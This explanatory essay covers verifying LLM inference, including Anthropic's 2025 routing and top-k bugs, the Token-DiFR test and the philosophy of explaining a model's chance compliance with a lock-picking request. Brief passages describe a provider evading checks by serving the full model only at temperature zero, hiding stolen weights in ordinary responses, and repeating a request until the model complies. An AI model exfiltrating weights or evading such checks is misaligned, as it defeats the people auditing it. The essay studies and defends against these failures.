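The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share on 29 August, and it reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers throughout a conversation. They could easily have taken these for the model's normal behaviour.

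On some TPU servers, an optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. A sampler could draw correctly from these probabilities and still produce such errors, because the probabilities differed from those the model's weights implied.

The top-k error was in the sampling code. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. This happened because the model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32, so two operations could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code to fix the underlying problem.

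Removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Ordinary rounding changes the top-ranked token only at a near-tie, but this bug could discard a token with a large lead. In the soup example at temperature 1, discarding *hot* would raise *cold* from 35 to 82 percent and *green* from 8 to 18 percent. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after approximate top-k, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

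Karvonen and colleagues describe the missing top tokens and the foreign characters as effects of a single bug, but Anthropic attributes them to separate faults.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month because the first reports looked like normal variation in user feedback. The company's evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

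Such a fault is easy to miss in a noisy evaluation. As a rough example, suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of test tasks, and a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests halves its success rate on those requests. The overall score would fall by 0.32 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, engineers would need about 245,000 runs from before the fault began and as many from after. If the fault affected 16 percent of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and about 600 runs on each side would be enough.

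### Other incidents

Severe faults are easier to recognise, because random sampling can put a strange word into one answer but can't plausibly make many users' answers incoherent at the same time. In February 2024, ChatGPT produced nonexistent words and incomplete sentences for hours, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI explained in its status report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), that an optimisation had introduced a bug, and that its GPU programs gave incorrect results in certain configurations. Seven minutes after its first public notice, OpenAI announced that it had identified the issue, and about seven and a half hours after the notice, it announced that ChatGPT was working normally again.

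In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in complex programming tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's technical blog post, links the problems to heavy server load. If load was the trigger, an investigator who reran the same prompts under light load might find nothing wrong.

The software around a correctly working model can also lower the quality of its output. In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made the model forgetful. A new hidden instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task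 needed more, and performance fell 3 percent on one evaluation. Anthropic found no fault in the servers that ran the model.

These changes altered the settings or the input, so an exact copy of the model would have given equally poor answers under the same conditions. Public incident notices can help an investigator identify such causes, but they can be late or incomplete. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) had named two issues by 12 September 2025, and the postmortem five days later described three.

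### Comparing each token with a trusted copy

An exact replay compares whole texts, so one token flip can make everything after it different. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), avoids this by checking each token separately:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model's weights, the number format, the sampling settings and a seed.
2. The provider generates a response with that seed.
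3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished response into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position.
4. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the Gumbel noise, adds it to the logits and finds the token with the highest total.
5. The verifier measures how far the provider's token falls short of that winner.
6. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be correct.

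The shortfall, or margin, is

$$\delta = (z_w + T G_w) - (z_c + T G_c)$$

where *w* is the recomputed winner, *c* is the token that the provider claims to have sampled, *z* is a logit, *G* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. In the soup example at temperature 1, the totals for *hot*, *cold* and *green* were 2.09, 3.00 and 0.37. If the provider's text contains "cold", the margin is zero. It is 0.91 for "hot" and 2.63 for "green".

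Rounding alone can reverse the order of two totals only if it shifts the difference between them by at least the margin. Between NVIDIA chips in BF16, that shift was typically about 0.06. Rounding could easily explain a reversal when the margin is 0.05, but a margin of 0.91 would suggest another cause.

The trusted copy reads the provider's text instead of generating its own, so a flip at token 20 doesn't affect the check at token 21. Karvonen and colleagues note that reading a text is also often three to five times as fast as generating it.

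A shared seed makes the test strict, because without one any plausible token could have come from a legitimate draw. When the provider and the verifier used the same seed, they agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens in correct runs. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same likelihood test to detect data, such as stolen model weights, that an attacker has hidden in ordinary responses.

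### Which faults the test detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts at temperature 1, first with the correct settings and then with one deliberate error at a time. They measured how well a batch's average margin showed whether its tokens came from a correct or a faulty run.

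The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores cover only alarm thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 percent of correct batches.

| Deliberate error | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
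| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The abstract reports a score above 0.999 for 4-bit compression at 300 tokens, but that score covers all alarm thresholds, including those with many false alarms. The score is 0.98 under the stricter measure. With the two smaller models, the test needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit compression or a wrong seed, and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect 8-bit compression of the stored data.

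The test needs many tokens because smaller errors rarely change the selected token. Often more than 95 percent of tokens from a misconfigured server still match the trusted copy. Accepting several GPU setups as correct makes detection harder, because their rounding differences can hide a small error. When the verifier used the same setup as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal even the change in temperature.

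These scores may be too optimistic for an investigator with one suspicious response. Karvonen and colleagues drew tokens at random from many responses, and 300 tokens from a single response are likely to be less varied. They also trained a separate detector for each known error and tried several caps for the margins. The right cap could cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold, but an investigator who doesn't know what went wrong can't choose the cap to suit it.

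To simulate a sampling bug, the researchers made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities for 1 percent of tokens and pick at random from the top 2 or the top 32. The top-32 bug was obvious with Llama 3.1 8B because the share of tokens that the correct top-k and top-p settings would have excluded rose from 0.04 to 0.91 percent. The top-2 bug is harder to detect because the tokens it produces are all plausible, and the average margin didn't reveal it with Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the researchers set all but the most extreme margins to zero before averaging, 10,000 tokens were enough to perfectly separate the buggy sampler from the correct one.

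A batch of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 tokens affected by that bug. If a fault instead inserted one wrong token into every thousandth response, and each response had 500 tokens, a batch of the same size would have only a 2 percent chance of containing the error. No method of averaging could find it in the other 98 percent of batches.

If a user has reported a strange word, the verifier can check that word directly. In an English answer, a Thai word with a margin of 10 would be strong evidence of a fault. A margin of 2 would be weaker evidence, because about one in 10,000 tokens exceeded 1.9 even in correct runs of Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, a 500-token response has about a 5 percent chance of containing such a token. Rounding can produce these larger margins near the top-p cut-off, where a tiny shift can exclude the winning token from one computation but not the other.

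### Five providers of the same model

Sampling at temperature zero uses no random noise, so anyone with the weights can run the test without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, and checked about 500,000 tokens from each company against their own BF16 copy of the model. They also tested compressed versions of their copy to see what scores compression would produce.

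Groq's score fell between those of the uncompressed copy and the copy with 8-bit attention data, which fits the nearly uncompressed model it advertised. Silicon Flow scored close to the copy with 8-bit weights, as it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with different hidden instructions, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not that the provider runs a worse model.

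The result may not apply to normal use at higher temperatures. A dishonest provider could run the full model for requests at temperature zero, which are likely to come from testers, and a cheaper one for the rest. Checking the higher-temperature requests requires the sampling seed.

### Tests that need no seed

A simpler test for sampled text uses cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the provider's tokens under the trusted copy. The average rises if a compressed model often samples tokens that have low probability under the full model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test requires five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as compression. It did better than Token-DiFR on the small temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, because a higher temperature directly raises the average surprisal.

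A provider can cheat this test by lowering the temperature. For a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, a temperature of 0.89 brought the average surprisal back to the expected level, and the test performed little better than chance. A change of topic can also affect the average. A list of consecutive numbers has a much lower surprisal than a list of random numbers, even if the model works correctly on both.

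Activation-DiFR needs the provider's cooperation. The provider compresses some of the network's internal values into a short fingerprint and sends it with the text, and the verifier compares it with a fingerprint from the trusted copy. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with a score of 0.985 under the strict measure. But a fingerprint doesn't show how the provider chose the words. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit a valid fingerprint. This would save no computation, so the method works better against cost-cutting than against manipulation of the text.

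Black-box tests use only the texts that a service returns, and ask whether two services have the same output distribution. Karvonen and colleagues describe one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, called Model Equality Testing. It collects responses to the same prompts from a trusted source and from the service under test, and compares how similar responses are within each collection and between the two:

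$$\text{difference} = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are responses from the trusted source, *y* and *y′* are responses from the other service, and *k* measures similarity, for example by counting the positions where two texts have the same character. The bars denote averages over pairs. If the distributions are the same, the difference is zero apart from sampling noise.

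Suppose the trusted source completes the soup sentence at temperature 1 and the other service secretly uses 0.5. Two words from the trusted source match 46 percent of the time, two from the other service 59 percent, and one from each 51 percent. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives a difference of about 0.03. To judge whether this could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the collections many times and recalculate the difference each time.

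A rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues takes one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each response by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's score ranks among the local ones. If both sample from the same distribution, these ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. Zhu and colleagues reported that the test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from uncompressed ones. Karvonen and colleagues say that Token-DiFR can distinguish them within a few thousand tokens, but they compare results from separate studies, and Token-DiFR is their own method.

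The tests have different requirements:

| Test | Copy of the weights | Seed and sampler code | Needed from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR, sampled text | Yes | Yes | Text |
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Yes | No | Text |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | No | Text |
| Activation-DiFR | Yes | No | Internal fingerprints |
| LOGIC, a method by Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | Text and the 20 highest log-probabilities at some positions |
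| Rank-based test | Yes | No | Text |
| Model Equality Testing | No | No | Text, plus responses from a trusted source |

Model Equality Testing is the only one of these that outsiders can use on a model with secret weights. A customer could compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, or compare responses from before and after a suspected change. A difference wouldn't prove that someone had replaced the model, because a new hidden instruction also changes the distribution of responses.

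Black-box tests also reveal little about any single response. They might show that a chatbot's insult rate had changed, but not whether a fault caused a particular insult. They can easily miss intermittent faults, too. When the routing fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, a test of 100 independent requests would have had a 45 percent chance of including no affected requests.

### What the verifier has to rely on

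A customer of a closed service doesn't have the weights, so the provider or an auditor with access to them must run any token-level test. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a computation without anyone repeating it. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, far too slow for a working service.

The verifier also has to decide what counts as correct. Running the uncompressed Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced an average margin of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from compressing the weights to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison because they considered the differences too large to accept as noise. If they had counted those runs as correct, compression would have been harder to detect.

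A trusted copy can contain the same bug as the server. If both used the faulty top-k operation in the same way, both could discard the same token, and the margin would be zero. Anthropic's test code for the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a check on different hardware could have revealed the error. A trusted copy is therefore best for finding bugs when it uses different software or chips from the server, although this adds rounding differences that make small faults harder to detect.

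For sampled text, the verifier also needs the exact code that turns the seed into noise. vLLM publishes this code and accepts a seed with each request, but a provider with a private sampler would have to disclose how it works. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, complicates the check because a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The provider would have to record how the system selected each token so that the verifier could check the result. Karvonen and colleagues outline a method for this but do not test it.

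### Did the fault change this output?

Proving that a server was faulty doesn't prove that the fault caused a particular response. If every token in the response has a margin of zero, the trusted copy would have produced the same text with the same seed, so the fault didn't change the wording. This is often true of short answers. If 95 percent of tokens match and mismatches are independent, a 10-token answer has a 60 percent chance of matching completely, while a 200-token answer has almost none.

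If some tokens don't match, the verifier can let the trusted copy continue from the first mismatch with the same noise. Suppose the faulty server's response contains an insult and the recomputed one is polite. Then, barring rounding differences, the stated model working as intended would have produced a polite response on that occasion, so the fault caused the insult. If both responses contain an insult, the verifier can't blame the fault for it, even if the wording differs.

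When nobody recorded the seed, the investigator can still compare how often the two models produce such an output. If the compressed model produces an insult in 5 percent of runs and the full model does so in 1 percent, at least four in five of the compressed model's insults would not have occurred with the full model. But the investigator can't tell whether the insult a particular customer received was one of them.

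## Can an outcome that came about by chance be explained?

If the server worked correctly, an unusual response may be an improbable draw from the stated model's distribution. Suppose a user writes, "I'm training as a locksmith. How do I pick this lock?" and the model complies. For simplicity, assume that the first word settles the outcome. In 90 percent of runs the model starts with "Sorry" and refuses, and in the other 10 percent, including this one, it starts with "Sure" and gives instructions.

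An investigator who reports that the model complied "by chance" may be right without having explained anything. Philosophers of science have long argued about such cases, usually using examples like radioactive atoms or wheels of fortune. Salmon's *Probabilistic Explanation* dates the first systematic account to a 1962 paper by Carl Hempel.

### Must an explanation make the outcome likely?

Hempel's *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968) contrasts two kinds of explanation. In a deductive-nomological explanation, a statement that the event occurred follows logically from a law and the facts of the case. In an inductive-statistical explanation, the law gives only a probability, which must be high enough that someone who knew the facts would have expected the event. On this account, the 90 percent refusal rate explains a refusal, but nothing explains the compliance.

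Hempel's demand has some appeal, because people often ask "why?" when something surprises them, and a good answer removes the surprise. Mellor's *Probable Explanation* (1976) defends it with the example of smoking. Even if smoking raises the probability of cancer, Mellor thinks it explains a smoker's cancer poorly if the probability stays below one half.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, objects to Hempel's account using a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. Hempel could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same process produces both results. He also couldn't explain why it stopped at any particular one of the 100 places, although it has to stop somewhere. Language models make this problem worse because the exact wording of nearly every long response is improbable, so Hempel could explain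 why a model refused but not why it refused in that exact wording.

Hempel's explanations also depend on what the investigator knows, because he requires them to use the narrowest class of cases known to have a different probability. Someone who knows only the prompt would expect a refusal, but after seeing the word "Sure" they would expect compliance and could explain it. The same problem then arises for "Sure", which had a probability of 10 percent. Similarly, when resampling locates a fork in a response, the fork can explain what came after it but not why the model took that branch.

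Richard Jeffrey argued that explaining a chance outcome means understanding the process behind it, and that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that people can treat them as certain, an exception Railton considers inconsistent. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replaced the requirement of high probability with one of statistical relevance, so a factor can help explain an event by changing its probability, even if the event remains unlikely.

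Sober supports this view with an example from genetics in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses*. If both parents carry one copy each of gene variants A and B, a child has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies of A. When that happens, the parents' genes explain it, despite the low probability. Now suppose the model would comply in only 1 percent of runs if the user left out the sentence about training as a locksmith. That sentence raised the probability tenfold, so it belongs in Salmon's explanation.

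But the same facts would explain a refusal in the next run equally well. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, concludes that probabilistic theories explain the probability of an outcome but never the outcome itself. A coin's composition and the way someone tosses it can explain its probability of landing heads, but not why it landed heads on one toss, however high that probability is. In his view, an explanation must identify what the outcome depends on. Adding the locksmith sentence changes the compliance rate, but the model can comply or refuse with or without it.

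Woodward's position excludes many explanations that people normally accept. Lewis points out in *Causal Explanation* that people who believe chance affects almost everything still believe that sex causes pregnancies. If chance affects conception, Woodward would have to say that sex explains only the probability of a pregnancy, not the pregnancy itself.

Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues from the practice of statistical physicists that the size of a probability does affect how well it explains an outcome. On this view, the 10 percent rate can explain the compliance, but less well than the 90 percent rate explains a refusal. The view is more convincing for large numbers of runs. If 10,000 users sent the locksmith request, the probability that between 900 and 1,100 of them got instructions would be about 99.9 percent. The 10 percent rate seems to explain a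 total in that range much better than it explains any one response.

Woodward rejects even this explanation, because the total was still not certain. He also criticises an argument that supports Strevens's view by linking explanation to evidence. If a toss lands heads, that seems to support the hypothesis that the coin has a 70 percent chance of heads, while tails seems to count against it, so the hypothesis should explain heads better than tails. But exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses would strongly support the same hypothesis, even though that result has a probability of only 2.75 percent if the hypothesis is true. By the same reasoning, the hypothesis should explain this improbable result well. Woodward responds by separating how well a hypothesis explains a result from how well the result supports it.

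### Deriving the chance and reporting the outcome

Railton keeps Hempel's demand for a logical argument but changes its conclusion. His example is an atom of uranium-238 that happens to decay during a very short interval. Quantum theory gives every such atom a tiny probability of decaying in that time, so it follows logically that this atom had that probability. Railton then adds, as a separate statement, that the atom did decay. Applied to the locksmith request, his explanation would have four parts:

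1. The weights, the sampler and the settings imply that the model starts its response to this prompt with "Sure" with a probability of 10 percent.
2. This run used that prompt, model, sampler and settings.
3. Therefore, compliance had a probability of 10 percent in this run.
4. The model did comply.

An explanation is correct only if its premises are true, whatever the investigator believes. Suppose half of all requests go to servers with a stricter hidden instruction, where the model complies in 1 percent of runs, and the other half go to servers where it complies in 19 percent. The average is 10 percent, but no run has a 10 percent chance of compliance. Railton would say that an explanation based on the average is false, however accurately it predicts the total number of compliant runs.

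The obvious objection is that the fourth part only reports the event that needed explaining. Without it, the argument explains only the probability, which Woodward thinks is all that can be explained. Railton replies that anyone who wants a further reason why a chance event occurred is asking for "chances without chance". He adds that reporting the outcome lets an investigator connect one explanation to the next. This suits language models because once the model has produced "Sure", that word helps explain the instructions it writes next.

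Railton also wants the probability to come from an account of the mechanism. Running the network gives the probability of "Sure" almost exactly, but the billions of multiplications explain little about why it is 10 percent. A measured rate explains even less, so by his standard most explanations of language model outputs are incomplete.

### Why comply rather than refuse?

Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Even a chance event has a causal history. When a model complies with a request, that history includes the model's training and the user's prompt, so "Why did the model comply?" has an answer. An answer to the contrastive question "Why did it comply rather than refuse?" must cite something in the history that would have been absent if the model had refused.

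Lewis illustrates the difference with his own travels. He visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also led him to Melbourne, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would equally have been part of the history of a visit to Oxford. If a draw is truly random, everything that led up to it is the same whether the model complies or refuses, so nothing can explain why it did one rather than the other. According to Lewis, this is true whatever the probabilities, so it also applies to the common refusals.

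*The Explanation of Chance Events* objects that this distinction solves only part of the problem. If the chance of an event was fixed at some earlier time, the event still happened, in a sense, for no reason, even if it has an explanation. In the locksmith example, the 10 percent chance is fixed as soon as the network computes the logits for the first word.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls it "untenable" to accept explanations of chance events but reject all contrastive ones. As Sober presents Hitchcock's account, a factor is relevant to why one outcome occurred rather than another if it changes the probability of the first, given that one of the two occurs. Suppose half of the people who ask about locks include the locksmith sentence, and the model complies with 5.5 percent of all these requests but 10 percent of those that include the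 sentence. The sentence is then relevant to why the model complied rather than refused.

Sober replies that relevance isn't enough. The sentence also lowers the probability of a refusal, from 94.5 to 90 percent, so it is just as relevant to why the model refused rather than complied in the next run. In his account, the causes must make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative. The 10 percent rate can therefore explain why the model complied rather than doing something rarer, such as answering in Latin, but not why it complied rather than refused.

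Sober's rule creates an arbitrary boundary. If the model complied in 51 percent of runs, he would allow an explanation of why it complied rather than refused, but at 49 percent he wouldn't, although the random draw matters about equally in both cases. Lewis's account avoids this problem because it treats all probabilities alike.

Contrastive questions are easier to answer when they compare two cases with different histories. Lipton's example in *Making a Difference* is paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis develop. If Smith has paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, doesn't, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones became ill, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Similarly, suppose another user sent the locksmith request through an app that blocks all answers about locks. The absence of that filter explains why the first user rather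 than the second got instructions, although a refusal was likely even without a filter.

### Four questions about one response

People who ask why the model complied may want to know why compliance was possible at all. In the example, training had made "Sure" unlikely but not impossible, the operator used a temperature above zero, and no cut-off removed the word. A top-p setting of 0.85 would have left only "Sorry". This answer is informative because it identifies several things someone could change.

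They may instead want to know why the rate was 10 percent and not 1. This question has the most useful answer, and even Woodward accepts that probabilities can be explained. The locksmith sentence raised the rate, which an investigator can confirm by running the prompt with and without it. The answer also suggests that a professional reason may make the model more willing to answer other requests. The investigator can test this with users who say they are nurses or electricians.

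A partial explanation of why the model complied in this particular run consists of the prompt, the one-in-ten compliance rate and the fact that this run was one of those that complied. It can also include what Lewis calls negative information. In his example, someone asks why a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead and is told that it was a coincidence. This answer names no cause, but it rules out a plot. Similarly, "by chance" is a useful answer for a security team if it means that investigators looked for an attack, a changed hidden instruction and a server fault and found none.

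Asking why the model complied in this run rather than the next gets the least informative answer. If the two runs had different hidden instructions, or a faulty server processed one of them, that difference may explain the result. But if the prompt, model, settings and rounding were the same, only the random numbers differed.

### Does the seed explain the outcome?

An engineer could object that the outcome didn't really come about by chance, because the seed determined the draw. Suppose the sampler uses the inverse transform and selects "Sure" for any random number below 0.10. The seed in the next run produced 0.62, but the seed in this run produced 0.04, so the model was certain to comply in this run.

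Railton would agree with the engineer. He writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance", and he excludes ordinary gambling devices if their results depend only on unknown starting conditions. A pseudorandom number generator is an even clearer case, because anyone with the seed can calculate its output.

The seed also explains why the model complied rather than refused. The random number 0.04 was part of the history of the compliance and, with this prompt, couldn't have been part of the history of a refusal, so it meets Lewis's condition. Sober argues that a true deterministic theory explains every contrast of this kind. Woodward's objection no longer applies, because the outcome now follows from the starting conditions. The explanation also meets Hempel's standard, since the probability of compliance given the seed is 100 percent.

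However, a complete causal explanation can be almost useless. The calculation that turned the seed into 0.04 had nothing to do with locks. If a slightly different prompt reduced the range for "Sure" to 0.03, the same seed would lead to a refusal. The seeds that lead to compliance have nothing in common except that they produce a number below 0.10, so knowing one of them doesn't help predict the model's response to other prompts or fresh seeds.

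Even the explanation that cites the seed depends on the model's probabilities. The number 0.04 produced "Sure" only because every number up to 0.10 was assigned to that word. This weakens Railton's objection to explaining the outcome by its probability. He rejects probabilities that merely describe a deterministic process and play no part in producing its results. In a language model, the logits determine which random numbers produce which word, so the 10 percent probability helps produce the result even though the draw is pseudorandom. When a decision is spread over many tokens, this is true only of the individual token probabilities. The overall compliance rate summarizes many possible paths, and the server never computes it.

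Lewis lists several ways a correct explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may cover a part of the causal history that the listener doesn't care about, or contain more information than the listener can handle. A record of the seed and every calculation would have both faults for someone who wants to know what the next trainee locksmith will be told. That person can treat the draw as truly random, as Beckers does in his idealised reading, without losing anything they need.

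### Who accepted the 10 percent rate?

Two people may agree completely about the causal history of a car crash even if one blames the driver's drunkenness and the other blames a bald tyre. According to Lewis, they disagree only about which part of that history matters most for their purposes, for example because it deserves blame or is easiest to correct. The random number 0.04 deserves no blame, and correcting it would change only one response, whereas the probabilities depend on decisions that people made.

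One of those decisions is the temperature. Beckers notes that different settings effectively correspond to different language models, so whoever sets the temperature also chooses how often the model complies. The table shows the effect of temperature when the first word determines the outcome. The last column is for a second request, which the model complies with in 60 percent of runs at temperature 1.

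| Temperature | Compliance, locksmith request | Compliance, second request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

An operator who lowered the temperature to stop the model from complying with the first request would make it comply more often with the second. Adjusting the temperature is therefore a poor substitute for better training or a filter, and the developer shares responsibility for probabilities that no single temperature setting can correct.

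An operator has control over how often the model complies, even though nobody can say why this run complied rather than refused. If 5,000 people a month send the locksmith request, about 500 will get instructions, and in 95 percent of months the number will be between about 460 and 540. An operator who knows the rate and keeps the settings accepts roughly that many compliant responses, without knowing which users will get them. The operator could still argue that nobody controlled the outcome of this run, because nobody can explain why it wasn't a refusal. Some philosophers argue similarly about free will, regarding a choice as mere luck if nothing explains why the person made it rather than another. Elzein believes that other authors have already successfully challenged the assumption that control requires a contrastive explanation. The operator's case is simpler than the free will case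 because the operator had control over the rate.

Whether it is reasonable to accept a given chance that a model will provide potentially harmful instructions depends on the possible harm and on what reducing that chance would require. A one-in-ten chance may be acceptable for instructions on opening a common lock but not for instructions on making a weapon. Users can bear responsibility too. At that rate, someone who sends the request 22 times, each time in a new chat, has a 90 percent chance of getting instructions at least once, so luck is a poor explanation for their success.
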